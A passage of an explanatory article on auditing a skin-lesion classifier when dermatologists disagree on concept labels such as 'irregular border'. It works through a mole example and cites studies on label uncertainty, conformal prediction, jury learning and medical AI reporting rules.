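Auditors can repeat the calculation with each expert's labels. This takes almost no extra work, because the classifier's diagnoses stay the same and nobody has to run it again.

| Labels | Irregular border | Other moles | Gap | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 30% | 13.3% | 16.7 points | 0 to 33 |
| Expert B | 20% | 20% | 0 points | −18 to 18 |

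The intervals account for chance in which 100 moles were in the test. They are so wide that the audit would be inconclusive even if the experts agreed. A larger test would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't remove the difference between the two gaps if A and B kept labelling as they do now.

The labels also suggest why the experts disagree. B never marks a border that A leaves unmarked. Random slips would probably have produced some marks by B alone, so B seems to be using a higher threshold or a narrower definition. The auditors can ask both experts what they count as irregular. If A counts edges that fade into the skin and B counts only notched ones, the auditors can replace "irregular border" with two concepts. They could then report the classifier's high error rate on the 15 contested photographs as a finding about fading edges, which neither expert's original labels could have shown.

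Auditors can compare a model with each expert separately only if they know who gave each label. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with one dermatologist at a time. All three dermatologists had judged the photographs usable in 318 cases, but the public data didn't always show clearly which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, and the researchers could work this out in only 78. Those 78 cases had more diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 left out, so the results may not apply to easier cases.

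### Contested cases on their own

The classifier is wrong on 7 of the 15 contested photographs (47%), compared with 13 of the other 85 (15%). The 95% interval for the contested group is wide, from about 25% to 70%, but all of it is above 15%. A clinic could act on this result by asking a dermatologist to check the classifier's diagnosis whenever a border is doubtful, without first settling what "irregular" means.

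Dropping the contested photographs would give a gap of 6.7 points (20% against 13.3%) and hide the group with the most errors. Dropping contested cases can remove even more of the relevant data when a finding is rare. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed 201,079 German mammography screenings in which two doctors judged each case and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed in only 8% of cases, but based on the published proportions, those cases include about 40% of all "suspicious" findings.

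The same analysis shows how a comparison by level of agreement can mislead. On the cases where the doctors agreed, the human F1 score was 1.00 and the AI system's was 0.11. Elangovan and colleagues had no extra doctor to test, so they drew the human answers at random from the same labels used to set the reference. When both labels were the same, the human score had to be 1.00.

One recommendation is to report results separately by level of expert agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. The classifier in the example is right exactly 80% of the time, so it falls just outside that range. The recommendation concerns disagreement about the answer a model should give, and overall accuracy is a poor indicator of disagreement over a concept used to sort the cases.

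Experts can also agree on a wrong label. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that both neural networks and dermatologists consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 on ordinary images and 0.08 on these. This drop is partly due to the researchers choosing images that experts got wrong. But the dermatologists' agreement with each other fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275, which suggests that they made some of the same mistakes.

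### A range of plausible labels

The true gap could lie outside the range between the two experts' results, 0 and 16.7 points, because A could be right about some of the contested photographs and B about others.

| Contested photographs counted as irregular | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| The 8 that the classifier got right | −7.2 points |
| None (B's labels) | 0 points |
| All 15 (A's labels) | 16.7 points |
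| The 7 that the classifier got wrong | 25.7 points |

If the experts are right wherever they agree, the gap must lie between −7.2 and 25.7 points. The two extremes are unlikely, because the true borders would have to line up perfectly with the classifier's errors. Auditors can get a more realistic range by tossing a coin to label each contested photograph, calculating the gap, and repeating this many times. The gap then averages about 9 points, and 95% of the results fall between about −1 and 19. A soft label of 0.5 for each contested photograph gives the same average.

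This range assumes that each contested photograph is a separate question, which is reasonable if hair or blur made some borders hard to see. If A and B are using different definitions, the choice of definition settles all 15 labels at once. The gap is then 16.7 points under A's definition and 0 under B's, and neither definition gives a gap of 9 points. Auditors should find out why the experts disagree before choosing how to draw the labels.

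### Skin diagnoses with several plausible answers

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues used random draws to test classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions. Their data included 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with 1,939 cases in the test set. At least three dermatologists assessed each case, and each dermatologist ranked possible diagnoses by confidence, with ties allowed.

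Researchers had previously used a points system to combine these lists into one reference diagnosis. A dermatologist's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Tied diagnoses share the points for their place, and the diagnosis with the most points becomes the reference. One difficult case had six lists.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
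| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma or bruising | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

Haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 2.83 points and melanoma gets 2.33, so the reference diagnosis is haemangioma. But dermatologists who list more diagnoses give out more points in total. If each dermatologist had one point to divide in the same proportions, melanoma would win by 1.90 to 1.82. This small change in the scoring rule would change the reference diagnosis from a harmless growth to a cancer, even though the dermatologists' opinions stayed the same.

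Stutz and colleagues keep this uncertainty in the evaluation. In one of their two methods, they convert the points into shares s and draw many alternative sets of shares, λ, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1:

λ ~ Dirichlet(γ × s)

The number γ represents how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. A large γ keeps every draw close to the original shares, while a small γ lets the draws vary more, so a different diagnosis can rank first. Their other method, a Plackett–Luce model, treats each ranked list as a series of picks in which more plausible diagnoses tend to come earlier.

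They made 1,000 draws per case and checked how often a classifier's three suggested diagnoses included the draw's top diagnosis. In the case above, one classifier suggested haemangioma and two kinds of mole. It was right in 52% of draws with the Dirichlet method and 70% with the Plackett–Luce method. Another classifier, which suggested haemangioma, melanoma and an ordinary mole, was right in 99% and 100%. With haemangioma as the only reference diagnosis, both would have been scored as fully correct, even though the first left out melanoma.

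With a medium level of trust, the top diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's overall accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws of the labels. This gap may understate the problem, because the method draws labels for each case separately, so high and low results partly cancel out over many cases. They wouldn't cancel if some dermatologists consistently used a broader definition of a disease.

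Stutz and colleagues also grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk. This reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had plausible diagnoses in more than one group, so they point out that accuracy "on high-risk cases" is not well defined. A concept audit has the same problem because experts may disagree about which cases belong in the "present" group.

When Stutz and colleagues compared classifiers on their top two or three diagnoses instead of only the first, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed. A developer could therefore choose a different model depending on how the test treats the less likely diagnoses.

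One weakness of the approach is that nobody knows the right value of γ, so Stutz and colleagues report results for several. Another is that certainty about which answer leads can be high even when many experts disagree with that answer. If 600 of 1,000 dermatologists chose haemangioma, it would come first in almost every draw, even though 400 disagreed.

Two dermatologists also discussed some of the least certain cases with the researchers. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that dermatologists would often still disagree if more of them labeled the same photographs.

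### Letting a model give more than one answer

A model can also express doubt in its own output. Conformal prediction is a way of making a classifier return a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency. For "irregular border", the set could be "present", "absent" or both. Developers take a group of labelled cases, called the calibration set, and record the probability that the model gave to each correct label. For a target of 95%, they choose a threshold τ that about 95% of these probabilities reach. For a new photograph x, the set is

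C(x) = {every label k whose predicted probability is at least τ}

If the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source, the set will include the correct label at least 95% of the time on average.

That guarantee applies to whatever labels the developers used. Suppose five experts label 100 moles, agreeing on 70 and splitting three to two on 30. A model that always returns only the majority label covers the majority label 100% of the time, but it covers a randomly chosen expert's label only 88% of the time, because it matches all five experts on the 70 moles and three of the five on the other 30.

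In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) calibrated a skin-diagnosis classifier on majority-style labels to reach 72% coverage. Its coverage fell short by an average of 10% when measured against the dermatologists' opinions. They propose drawing calibration labels in proportion to those opinions instead. If experts split three to two in favor of "present" for a mole, it would be labeled "present" in about 60% of the draws and "absent" in the rest.

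The remedy closed the gap in practice, but its mathematical guarantee depends on the number of draws. One draw per case guarantees the full 72%, but the results vary a lot. Several draws make the results steadier, but repeated labels for the same case break an assumption of the usual proof, so the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, where α is the permitted miss rate. Here, that is a drop from 72% to 44%. Stutz and colleagues also give a version that nearly restores the full guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a different statistic for the same problem.

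The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a model could meet it by doing well on clear moles while leaving out the minority's answer on contested ones. Auditors of a concept bottleneck model should check how often it returns both answers on contested photographs.

Auditors should also check what a guarantee covers. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) uses conformal methods to select AI-generated concept labels. Its guarantees put limits on scores that other AI models calculate for how relevant, complete and varied the selected concepts are. The guarantees don't cover whether an expert would see the concept in the image.

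### What discussion settles and what it conceals

As with chest X-rays, discussion can correct an expert's oversight. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists independently labelled 499 photographs of the back of the eye and disagreed on 170. They then took turns reviewing each disputed case, explaining their reasoning in writing and changing their labels if they wished. Discussion of a case ended when all three agreed or after 15 turns.

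The written explanations showed where the disagreements came from. In some cases, the specialists needed a particular colour filter to see new blood vessels, so an instruction to use it could prevent the same disagreement in future. In a study with only ten participants, Schaekermann and colleagues also showed some of the discussions to less specialised eye-care workers. Those who read them understood the correct diagnoses better than those who saw only their own mistakes, and their average accuracy on new cases improved significantly for one of four diseases.

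Discussion works less well when experts want different definitions. Suppose A and B discuss the 15 contested moles and agree to call 8 of them irregular, including 3 that the classifier got wrong. The error rate becomes 8/33 for irregular borders and 12/67 for the rest, a gap of 6.3 points. If the auditors publish only the final labels, the experts appear to agree completely. Readers can't tell that the experts' own labels gave gaps of 16.7 and 0 points, or whether B was convinced or just gave way.

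A third expert who breaks the ties would have even more influence. A and B agree on 85 photographs, so a majority vote of three would let the third expert decide the other 15 and put the gap anywhere from −7.2 to 25.7 points. Auditors who use discussion or a tie-breaker should therefore keep the original labels and record the reason for each change.

Some disagreements are easier to prevent than to settle. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people who worked on medical imaging AI. One recalled that half the experts had read a question one way and half another, which made at least half of the data useless. The team learned to test its instructions on a small group first. A clinical specialist said that asking how confident an expert is that a condition "may be present" could add unpredictable noise.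 If the aim is to miss as few cases as possible, it is better to ask whether the condition can be ruled out.

Trial runs and clear instructions raise agreement, but they also give whoever writes the instructions power over the result. If the writer tells B to count fading edges, B's labels will match A's and the gap will be 16.7 points. This choice is legitimate if the auditors publish the definition and their reasons for it.

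### Choosing whose judgement counts

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, ask developers to choose openly whose judgments count. Their system judges whether online comments are toxic, a question on which social groups often disagree. It learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as one whose members are half women, and the system picks matching annotators, predicts their answers and combines them into a verdict. It can also show how a different jury would have decided.

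When content moderators tried the system, the juries they chose changed 14% of the verdicts. A majority vote also favours some people's judgements, but without anyone deciding that it should.

In the mole audit, the relevant groups might be skin-cancer specialists and family doctors, or dermatologists who use different definitions. Suppose the auditors choose a jury of 12 in which each member labels the way either A or B does. If seven members label like A, the majority label gives a gap of 16.7 points. Replacing two of those seven with members who label like B reduces the gap to zero. The auditors would have to justify whom they chose for the jury, and they should still report the result under the minority's labels.

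Predicting individual answers also takes far more data than most medical audits have. The toxicity dataset had labels from more than 17,000 people, while the mole audit has labels from two experts. With so few, predictions of how they would label a new case would mostly be guesses. Auditors can still use the main idea by saying in advance whose labels will decide the result and why, then using the labels those people actually gave.

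### The case for one reference label

Using one reference label has practical advantages. If every developer tests on the same labels, customers can compare their products. Labelling also costs less, since a second expert doubles the work. A single label also gives a clear result. Suppose a hospital decides in advance to reject any classifier with a gap above 10 points. The classifier fails with A's labels and passes with B's, but the hospital has to make one decision.

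Reporting each expert's results separately also creates more chances for false alarms. An audit of 48 concepts with two experts produces 96 gaps. If each gap had a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, about five would look significant even if the classifier had no weaknesses.

A reference label can be useful without being perfect. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, notes that a reference standard is by definition the best available method for telling whether a condition is present. For some conditions, that method is an expert's opinion.

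These are good reasons to name a main reference label before the audit begins, but not to hide the other labels. Products can still be compared on the main label when the report shows the others too. Using a single label doesn't make audits comparable if each hospital picks its own expert, because a hospital that hired expert A and one that hired expert B would reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

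Auditors can reduce the labeling work by asking the second expert to label only a random sample. In a sample of 30 of the 100 photographs, they would expect to find four or five contested ones. These are enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure the classifier's error rate on contested cases.

A decision rule can also allow for disagreement. The hospital could accept the classifier if it passes with every expert's labels, reject it if it fails with all of them, and otherwise call the result undetermined. A developer might exploit this rule by recruiting an expert with unusual views, so the hospital should choose the experts before it sees any results. It should also decide in advance what to do if the result is undetermined. For a cancer test, the safer choice is to delay approval until someone has studied the contested cases.

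Sometimes the disagreement is medical information. *The problem with the 'truth'*, an article about diagnosing endometriosis, points out that scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict, and that experts often describe degrees of suspicion. It argues that forcing a yes or no oversimplifies the disease and makes an AI system trained on those labels less credible to clinicians. It proposes soft labels, which are values between 0 and 1, but an auditor still needs each expert's label because a soft label of 0.5 doesn't show whether the same expert was stricter every time.

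### What rules and reporting standards require

Existing standards partly cover how to report expert disagreement. CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging that was updated in 2024, is the most specific. Researchers who follow it describe who annotated the images, what qualifications and instructions the annotators had, and how much their annotations varied. STARD-AI, a 2025 guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, builds on an older one under which researchers describe and justify their reference standard and explain how they handled unclear results.

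The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that companies explain how they established the reference standard, including the role of any clinicians, and describe the uncertainty in it. FDA guidance is not binding.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used for high-risk AI systems. Providers must manage steps such as annotation and labelling properly, state what the data are supposed to measure, and check for biases. The data must be as free of errors as possible. Article 10 sets no minimum number of annotators or level of agreement, and it has no rule on whether a contested label counts as an error. If A's and B's definitions are both reasonable, a provider could argue that either set of labels complies.

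These duties don't apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

None of these documents requires auditors to repeat an audit with each expert's labels. A company could report a kappa of 0.67, describe its experts' qualifications in full and publish only the result based on B's labels. Readers would know that the experts had disagreed, but not that the audit found a gap of 16.7 points using A's labels.

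### A model report

A report on the example could fit on one page:

> The classifier misdiagnosed 20 of 100 moles with biopsy results. We tested whether it did worse on irregular borders and set a limit of 10 percentage points for the gap in error rates before the test. Two dermatologists labelled all the photographs independently, without seeing the biopsy results or the classifier's diagnoses. Both marked an irregular border in 25 photographs, only A did in 15, only B did in none, and neither did in 60 (kappa 0.67). Agreement on positives was 89% for light skin (70 photographs) and 50% for dark skin (30 photographs). The result is undetermined because the classifier fails with A's labels, which give a gap of 16.7 points (95% interval 0 to 33), and passes with B's, which give a gap of 0 points (95% interval −18 to 18). If either expert may be right on each contested photograph, the gap could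 range from −7.2 to 25.7 points. The classifier misdiagnosed 7 of the 15 contested photographs (47%; 95% interval 25% to 70%) and 13 of the other 85 (15%). A counts edges that fade into the skin as irregular, B counts only notched edges, and we did not ask them to agree on one definition. Until a larger test is complete, a dermatologist should check the classifier's diagnosis of any mole with a doubtful border. The next test will label notched and fading edges separately and include more photographs of dark skin. We cannot detect irregular borders that both dermatologists missed. Each dermatologist's labels are available with this report.
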